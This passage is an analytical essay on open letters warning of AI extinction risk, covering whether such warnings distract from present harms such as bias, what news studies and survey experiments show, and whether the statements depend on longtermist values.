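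A better reply is that concern about one danger from AI tends to increase concern about others. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues this, but concedes that distraction sometimes happens. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing systems can magnify other existential risks. If AI-written falsehoods weakened trust in health authorities, for example, a government might respond too slowly to an engineered pandemic. A law against such falsehoods would then reduce both the present harm and the existential risk.

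Measures against present harms overlap only partly with measures against extinction. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which makes sense if discrimination is the main problem but might do nothing about a system that escapes control. They conclude that the distraction charge is "largely unsupported" but accept that some distraction is possible. Risto Uuk works for FLI.

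Critics often add that warnings of extinction serve AI companies, but the claim that these warnings distract from present harms can also serve those companies. Swoboda and colleagues name Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, among those who wanted to focus on current problems. A commercial motive doesn't make either the extinction statement or the argument about distraction wrong.

### How much room the texts give to present harms

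The Asilomar principles devote the most space to present harms, mainly under "Ethics and Values", but none of the 23 mentions discrimination, one of the best-documented harms of AI at the time. The 2015 letter names no harms, and near-term problems appear only in its attached paper.

The pause letter is harder to classify. Two of its four questions are about propaganda and jobs, and it asks for watermarks and for liability when AI causes harm. But it presents nearly all of this as about to happen, and it does not mention people whom faulty systems had already turned down for jobs.

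The 22-word extinction statement does not mention present harms. Its preamble refers to "important and urgent risks" without naming any, and newspapers could easily quote the statement without the preamble. The closest the Dialogues statements come to present harms is misuse, such as cyberattacks and help with weapons, and the participants were mostly concerned with what later systems would make possible.

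The charge that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms best fits the extinction statement and the Dialogues statements. But four researchers made the best-known version of it in response to the pause letter, which never mentions extinction and gives present harms more space than those statements do. The researchers were objecting to talk of powerful future machines in general.

Leaving a harm out of a short text is also weak evidence that the text distracts people from it. Doctors who sign a letter about antibiotic resistance aren't distracting anyone from road accidents. An omission matters only if the text changes what readers, editors or officials do about the harm it leaves out.

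### How much of the news is about extinction

If warnings of extinction took a large share of attention, they should be prominent in the news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to find the articles that reported negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into categories. An article could be in more than one.

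| Kind of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles reporting negative effects |
|---|---|
| Societal, including jobs, deception and politics | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including mental health and over-reliance | 14.2% |
| Content safety, including child abuse material and hate speech | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
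| Environmental | 1.9% |

Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13% of the articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk did. Allaham and colleagues conclude that news coverage focused more on tangible present risks than on the dangers of superintelligence. This is the best evidence against the second step of the charge, at least for the press.

The study's sample leaves out paywalled articles, and the model put about 15% of a test sample in plainly wrong categories. The researchers also dropped the categories that the model handled badly, including one about structure and power, so the study can't show how often the press covered the concentration of power that worried Gebru and her colleagues. It also counts a front-page story the same as a short item on an inside page. Because the figures pool almost three years of coverage, they don't show whether existential risk took a much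 larger share in the weeks after the extinction statement.

Comparing news outlets gives a rough test of the third step. If extinction stories crowd out present harms, outlets that run more of them should cover present harms less. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study of six countries, found that right-leaning American outlets wrote less than left-leaning ones about social, economic and environmental harm (25.7% of articles against 36.7%), but more about discrimination and toxic content (36.1% against 24.9%). Some of that additional coverage was about AI systems that were supposedly biased against conservatives, and politics explains the overall pattern better than a shortage of space does.

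Other evidence suggests that coverage did become more alarmed. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports a shift towards "a more cautious and even alarmist stance" after OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022. But such alarm can be about cheating or unemployment rather than extinction. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* mentions the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented journalism that foregrounds claims about extinction. This shows that such coverage exists, but not how common it is.

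A search on 8 June 2023, nine days after the extinction statement, found more than 2,000 articles, according to a University of Nottingham blog post. The search terms were "existential risk" and AI, or "artificial intelligence". The count is hard to use because, depending on how the database handled "or", it could include every article that mentioned artificial intelligence.

News coverage of AI grew enormously. According to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, almost any topic connected with AI got more coverage after November 2022 than before. Suppose a newspaper used to run 100 articles a month about AI, 20 of them about bias, and now runs 1,000, 100 of them about bias. Its coverage of bias has grown fivefold, but the share of its AI articles that are about bias has halved. A defender of the open letters can cite the growth and a critic can cite the smaller share, but neither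 figure is enough to determine how many articles about bias the newspaper would have run without the letters.

### What happens when people read about extinction

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments between February and June 2024 to test whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms. They published their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient result afterwards. The experiments had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. All came from Prolific, the survey website that Rethink Priorities had used for its poll.

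Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

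The existential headlines did change minds about existential risk. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Effect of existential headlines | Same measure in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 in Study 1, clearly significant | +0.12, not significant after correction |
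| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 in Study 2, not significant after correction | +0.07, no clear effect |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 in Study 2, just short of significance after correction | +0.11, no clear effect |

In every group in the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

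The fall of 0.42 points is the only result that supports the critics. Hoes and Gilardi corrected for running many tests, which is standard practice because some results will look significant by chance. The correction moved this result just above the usual 0.05 threshold, to an adjusted *p* of 0.051. But because the correction guards against false positives, it also makes it easier to conclude that there was no distraction. The better reason to discount the fall is that it did not recur in the third study, which was larger. However, the studies differed in ways that might matter, since only the second included Britons.

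The paper's title states that existential risk narratives "do not distract", which is a stronger claim than these results justify. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich news release, where she said that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

The design of the experiments limits what they can show even about individuals. Participants could rate every danger highly, so they did not have to choose among dangers as people with limited attention must. The control group read nothing, whereas a newspaper that drops a story about extinction prints another in its place. The charge is about what readers lose when that other story would have been about, say, biased policing software. The experiments also exposed people to one short set of headlines, not to years of coverage.

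*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a later study that tested messages on 1,063 people, is consistent with the main finding. It argues that concern about AI rises when the subject is lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health, and that talk of extinction engages people less, partly because they avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger with their own lives. If so, warnings of extinction engaged people too little to draw much public attention from present harms. The study's authors work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they were looking for the most effective message. The study also predates Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, when a warning of extinction drew wide public attention.

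### Legislators' time and research money

Public concern is only one part of the charge, and perhaps not the most important. Gebru and her colleagues wanted transparency laws, which depend on a small number of ministers, legislators and officials. These people can respond to a list of famous signatories even when the public doesn't. They also face stricter limits than survey participants do. A committee that has time for ten hearings on AI and gives six to future systems has four left for everything else, even if every voter is as worried about discrimination as before. A foundation with a fixed budget has the same problem.

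In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) also think the Zurich experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show how talk of extinction affects political agendas, funding and regulation.

The evidence about governments consists mostly of examples. Swoboda and colleagues point to US president Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. They also cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He objected that smaller, specialised models could be just as disruptive. California's decisions were the opposite of what we would expect if talk of extinction drew attention from present harms. Donald Trump later rescinded Biden's order, which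 shows that protections against present harms can disappear for reasons unrelated to extinction.

Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is a better example of talk of extinction drawing attention from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues accept that the summit emphasized existential risk, but consider this natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits focus on global warming instead of local air pollution. That may justify the organisers' choice, but ministers from many countries still spent much of their time together on future dangers when they could have discussed, for instance, the treatment of data workers, whom companies often hire abroad. The House of Lords has since warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

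Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 analysis which found that organisations working on AI ethics were still receiving grants, and that public interest in the subject, measured by Google searches, had held steady or grown. This counts against a sudden collapse in support but is weak evidence about slower shifts, because foundations often plan grants long in advance, and a group with steady funding may still have missed an increase that went elsewhere.

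A stronger test would track how a fixed resource, such as a national research council's budget for AI or the hours a parliament spends on it, was divided over several years, and record what received less when work on catastrophic risk received more. The critics would be right about that institution if the reductions fell mostly on studies of discrimination and labour. If they fell mostly on projects to make AI faster or cheaper, concern about extinction would have done very little damage to the victims of present harms.

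## Whether any of the texts depends on the value of the far future

Gebru and her co-authors blamed the pause letter's priorities on longtermism. None of the five texts gives the value of lives in the far future as a reason. The most distant period any of them explicitly mentions is "the decades and centuries ahead" in the Asilomar preamble, which refers to benefits. But a text can depend on a value without mentioning it. If the warnings made sense only to someone who cares about trillions of people who may never be born, most readers would have little reason to act on them.

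### The argument behind the extinction statement

CAIS published a conclusion without an argument, so any reconstruction is a guess at how a signatory might defend it. A simple version has four premises:

1. There is some chance that AI will kill everyone.
2. The death of everyone would be at least as bad as a pandemic or a nuclear war.
3. The priority a danger deserves depends on its probability multiplied by the harm it would do.
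4. People can make this danger less likely.

Whether AI could kill everyone and whether people could make that less likely are questions of fact, so the answers don't depend on how much anyone values future generations. Extinction would also be worse than a pandemic even if only people alive today counted, because it would kill everyone the pandemic would kill and everyone else too.

Future generations can enter the argument only through the rule about probability and harm, which doesn't specify whose harm counts and works whether or not future people are included. The title of *Big bang, low bar*, by a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, summarises the rule that the larger the possible harm, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. The rule applies to local dangers, such as a dam above a town, as well as to the end of the world.

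### Expected deaths among people now alive

About 8 billion people are alive today, so a 1% chance that AI kills all of them comes to 80 million expected deaths. This is an average over the possible outcomes, not a forecast that 80 million people will die.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, collect published estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, including several by the philosopher Toby Ord. The estimates are probabilities of disasters above a certain size. Multiplying each probability by the smallest death toll that would qualify gives a lower limit on expected deaths:

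| Danger | Estimate | Expected deaths, at least | Chance of extinction from AI with the same expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Forecasting site Metaculus: 7.6% chance of a fall in population of 10% or more by 2100 | 61 million | 0.8% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2008 survey at a conference on global catastrophes: 10% chance of at least 1 billion deaths and 2% chance of extinction, before 2100 | 240 million | 3% |
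| Full-scale nuclear war | Ord: 5% chance in the next 100 years, assumed to kill at least 5 billion | 250 million | 3.1% |

A 1% chance of extinction from AI is therefore enough to match engineered pandemics on the Metaculus figures, but not on the survey's. Someone who counts only living people and puts the chance below 0.8% can't claim that AI matches either estimate. But "alongside" in the CAIS statement needn't mean "equal to". Even on the survey's figure, the 80 million expected deaths from a 1% chance of extinction are a third of the expected toll from pandemics, which is large enough to keep AI on the list.

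Many estimates of the danger from AI are higher than 1%. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2022 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently and severely disempower humanity. If that 5% were all extinction, the expected death toll would be 400 million. But it also includes futures in which people survive, and researchers' answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in wording. The pandemic figures are not much more reliable. The AI and pandemic categories also overlap, because a pathogen designed with AI would belong to both.

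Counting future generations only partly helps the argument for a signatory whose estimate for AI is very low, because a pandemic could also cause extinction. Even if the loss of all future people is so bad that only the chance of extinction matters, the probability that AI has to match falls only from 3% to 2%, which is the chance of extinction that the respondents in 2008 gave for engineered pandemics.

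Counting future generations matters much more in the comparison with nuclear war, which few people expect to end humanity. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1% over the next century. If we treat that as the chance of extinction, then with future generations counted, about a 0.1% chance of extinction from AI is enough to match nuclear war, instead of the 3.1% required without them. Someone who puts extinction from AI at 0.5% would need to count future generations to rank AI equal with nuclear war, but counting them would still not make AI equal to engineered pandemics on the survey's figures.

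Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more public spending on preventing catastrophes, "even if future generations do not matter at all". They start from Ord's estimates for AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3%) and nuclear war (5%), which together give a 17% chance over a century, or about 1.85% per decade, of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. Since 5 billion is at least five-ninths of the world's population, an American alive today has roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

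More than half of that risk comes from Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe from AI. Counting all of it as mass death ignores the possibility that people live comfortably under machines they can't correct. The 1% is therefore probably too high by Ord's own estimates, unless risks it omits, such as pandemics that kill billions without ending humanity's prospects, offset this.

The case for longtermism may depend more on the danger from AI than the reverse. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that longtermists increasingly support their view by stressing existential risks, and that many name AI as the leading one this century. If the main arguments for AI risk fail, the case for longtermism gets weaker, but a person can fear dying in an AI catastrophe without relying on longtermism.

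### "Expected impact" and "existential"

Asilomar principle 21, which calls for planning in proportion to "expected impact", could depend much more heavily on the value of the far future, because the size of that impact varies with whether future people are counted. Lin's example of a 0.000001% risk to everyone comes to 75 expected deaths among the people alive in 2017. Someone who believes that another 10 trillion people could live in the future would add 100,000 expected lives to the loss at the same probability. If the number of future people were large enough, almost any chance of extinction would outrank every ordinary problem.

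Philosophers use the term Pascal's mugging for arguments of this kind, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss can seem to justify almost any sacrifice. Brennan writes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that longtermist philosophers generally treat them as paradoxes to solve rather than instructions to follow. Principle 21 is compatible with this reasoning but doesn't depend on it. To call the principle very reasonable, Selman needed only to think that the risk was not zero.

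The first two Dialogues statements use "existential", a word whose definition refers to humanity's long-term potential. But their signatories placed the danger "in the coming decades" and "within our lifetimes", when it would harm many people now alive. The later Venice statement does not use the word.

### The cost of a pause

The pause letter raises a different problem, because if advanced AI would cure diseases, some people would die during a delay who could have been saved. Anyone who counts only living people has to weigh those deaths against the lives that the delay might save.

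Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes this calculation and deliberately leaves future generations out of it. He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left to live. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007). If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

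(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same reasoning would give a limit of 33%.

FLI asked for a six-month pause. Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day, which makes about 31 million in six months. The hardest case for the letter is that superintelligence would have prevented all of these deaths and the pause would delay it by the full six months. Even then, the pause would save more lives than would be lost to the delay if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points, say from 5% to 4.5%, because 31 million is about 0.4% of the world's 8 billion people. If AI would have prevented only a tenth of the deaths, a reduction of 0.04 points would be enough.

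Nobody knows whether a six-month pause would have reduced the risk by that much, and the letter gives no figure. But a signatory could believe the pause would do so without giving any weight to future generations.

Longer delays are harder to justify in this way. On the same assumptions, about 62 million people die in each year of delay. If the chance of extinction is 5%, removing it entirely saves 400 million expected lives, and deaths during the delay would exceed that number in the seventh year. Bostrom uses a fuller model, in which safety research gradually reduces the risk, and finds that the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years. It is longer if the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow, or if people care less about years of life in the distant future. In many cases, he favours moving quickly to AGI, then pausing briefly before full deployment.

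Counting future people can change this answer completely. Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", on the lives humanity loses by developing technology slowly, considered all possible future people as well as those now alive. He writes in the 2026 paper that, from this point of view, even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk. A few extra decades matter little if a civilization might last for millions of years.

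Longtermism therefore makes the most difference to how long a delay can be justified. A six-month pause can be justified without it. FLI's 2025 call for a prohibition with no end date needs a stronger justification, which could be the value of future generations, a high estimate of the risk, or doubt that superintelligence would save many lives. Yudkowsky relies on a high estimate of the risk. On Bostrom's assumptions about medicine, a thirty-year ban would lead to nearly 1.9 billion more deaths, but Yudkowsky thinks everyone would probably die without a ban.

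The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström disliked where Bostrom's calculation led. In *Full speed ahead*, he called the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He had himself in mind as well as future generations. He was 58, and wrote about his own chances of reaching 65 before an AI apocalypse killed him.

Bostrom hadn't claimed that only living people matter. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, someone who is apparently Bostrom replies that he wouldn't call that view "the correct stance" but thinks it could be one part of a more plausible view.

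### What organisers wrote about cosmic futures

The critics have good reason to connect the texts with longtermism, since several people associated with them wrote at length about cosmic stakes. Tegmark, who co-founded FLI, published *Life 3.0*, which has a chapter on "Our Cosmic Endowment", in the same year as the Asilomar principles. Bostrom, who bases his case for prioritizing existential risks on the value of a vast future, spoke at the Puerto Rico conference, and the pause letter cites his *Superintelligence*.

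These writings are better evidence about Tegmark than about the extinction statement. CAIS and Krueger produced that statement, and readers who checked the first lists of signatories for the two 2023 texts did not find Bostrom. Tegmark's book shows that at least one organiser of FLI's texts thought about the far future, but it doesn't show that he would have been indifferent to AI risk otherwise, since he could also have been concerned about people alive today.

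### Gebru and Torres's reading

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, gave the fullest version of the charge in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Some of these mainly aim to enhance human beings or settle space, while effective altruism aims to use evidence to do as much good as possible. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres says the acronym avoids repeating so many names.

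DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* argues that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI are rooted in Anglo-American eugenics. It also argues that AI developers use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid answering for harm they do now. On this reading, warnings of extinction and promises of utopia both make AGI the most important subject in the world and leave the future in the hands of the people building it.

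Torres has also criticised how longtermists rank harms. In a passage that Brennan quotes, Torres wrote that on the longtermist view the biggest tragedy of an AI apocalypse "wouldn’t be the 8 billion deaths of people now living" but the "nonbirth" of trillions of others. Torres asks which actions would be ruled out if paradise were at stake.

This is a serious objection to some longtermist arguments. Shulman and Thornley, who want longtermists to succeed in politics, make a related one. They think a prominent longtermist argument "overshoots" because it implies that governments should impose extreme burdens on living people for minuscule reductions in existential risk. But the 2023 statement doesn't call for such burdens. It compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which adds AI to an existing list of problems without removing the others.

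Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* applies Gebru and Torres's idea to the warnings themselves. According to the article, the philosopher William MacAskill holds that even a small percentage chance of AI destroying future people should make the danger rank alongside climate change. Concern for future people may have been MacAskill's reason, but concern for people now alive is another, since a small percentage chance of killing all of them already means tens of millions of expected deaths.

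Brennan makes the most direct reply to Torres. Brennan says that people who worry about AI generally expect it to become dangerous within decades, and knows of no significant number who have reorganised their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance. In Brennan's view, the disagreement is about facts, because people who think AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it, while others will worry more about climate change. "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it," Brennan concludes. Brennan also objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven views as holding all of them.

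Brennan is right about the extinction statement but overstates the general point. Philosophy matters a great deal to someone who puts the risk at 5% and must choose between waiting five years and waiting fifty. It also matters to anyone who thinks the probability is tiny. The objection about treating the movements as one is a fair criticism of some of Torres's writing. But according to a note by Globaia, which has made a simplified guide to the 2024 paper, the paper's claim covers only the ideologies that drive the race for AGI and doesn't attribute every view to everyone connected with them.

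Torres's own comment on the day of the extinction statement suggests a different motive. "Extinction would directly affect the elite, which is why they care about mitigating risks," Torres wrote, in a quotation edited by HOLO's *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (2023). Executives who fear for their own lives could sign without caring about people in the far future. Both motives could have played a part if longtermists led the campaign and frightened executives signed, but fear would explain the signatures without longtermism.

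### Common ground or withheld reasons

There are two main explanations for why the texts don't mention cosmic stakes. People with different ethical views may have signed statements limited to the concerns they shared. Or the drafters may have cared most about the far future but left it out because readers would have found it strange.

Hendrycks said he wanted to unite people who disagreed about risks and remedies, which fits the first explanation. The replies of early signatories of the pause letter fit it too. Koppel, who worried most about extinction, told Struckman and Kupiec that the letter's purpose was to win over a wide range of people by offering "some common ground". Rosman said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, and that he had signed because "on average the sentiment is aligned" with his beliefs. None of the headings Struckman and Kupiec use to sort the respondents'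 concerns is about distant generations.

Torres, one of longtermism's best-known critics, is an even better example of common ground. Brennan reports that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is a longer halt than the pause letter requested.

A broad coalition of signatories, however, is weak evidence about the drafters' motives. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) reports that scientists, politicians, entrepreneurs and artists signed FLI's later statement. They can hardly all be longtermists, but drafters who wanted to hide a longtermist motive would also write a text that such a varied group could sign.

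The second explanation has some support too. FLI's leaders believed the danger was greater than the pause letter described, so they were willing to understate their views in public. Longtermists also have a practical reason to leave out the far future. One participant in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* observed that voters and governments usually place little weight on people who might be born in future millennia. Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists to commit to cost-benefit analysis in politics, partly because a policy based on the overwhelming value of future lives would be democratically unacceptable.

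A drafter who followed that advice would leave out a reason but wouldn't necessarily deceive anyone. Suppose a vegetarian who cares mainly about animals tells a friend that beans are cheaper than beef. She hasn't given her own reason, but the friend can check the prices. Similarly, a reader of the extinction statement can ask whether AI might kill people now alive, and the answer doesn't depend on what Krueger or Tegmark think about space. The omission would mislead only if the drafter privately thought the danger to living people was too small to justify the request.

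"Concealed" also seems the wrong word for views that Tegmark and Bostrom published in books and papers under their own names. Someone who read only the 22-word extinction statement would not have known about these views, but a journalist could easily have found them. On the present evidence, a search for common ground explains the statement better than concealment does. This is less certain for FLI's texts, because their organisers' interest in cosmic futures is better documented and nobody has published a full record of the drafting.

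Early drafts and correspondence would be the most useful evidence. A deleted sentence about future generations would show that the drafters had considered the subject, and a note beside it might show why they dropped it. A note that half the laboratory heads would refuse to sign would support the first explanation, while a note that the public must not learn the drafters' real reason would support the second. The known changes are the deleted mention of GPT-5 in the pause letter and the apparent change to the spending figure in Venice, and neither concerns future generations.

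Researchers could also ask drafters about cases in which the interests of living and future people conflict. For example, they could ask whether drafters would still want a thirty-year halt if the chance of extinction were 2% and superintelligence would otherwise cure most diseases. Someone who cared only about the living would have to say no, because far more of them would die during the wait than it could save, but someone motivated by the value of the far future might say yes.

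The organisers' spending could also help show whether they withheld a longtermist motive. Shulman and Thornley describe refuges to help civilization recover from a catastrophe as a "pure longtermist" good, one that does little for people now alive but might greatly improve humanity's long-term prospects. None of the five texts asks for refuges. The case that the organisers withheld such a motive would be much stronger if they had put most of their own money into projects like these while asking governments only for audits and safety research.
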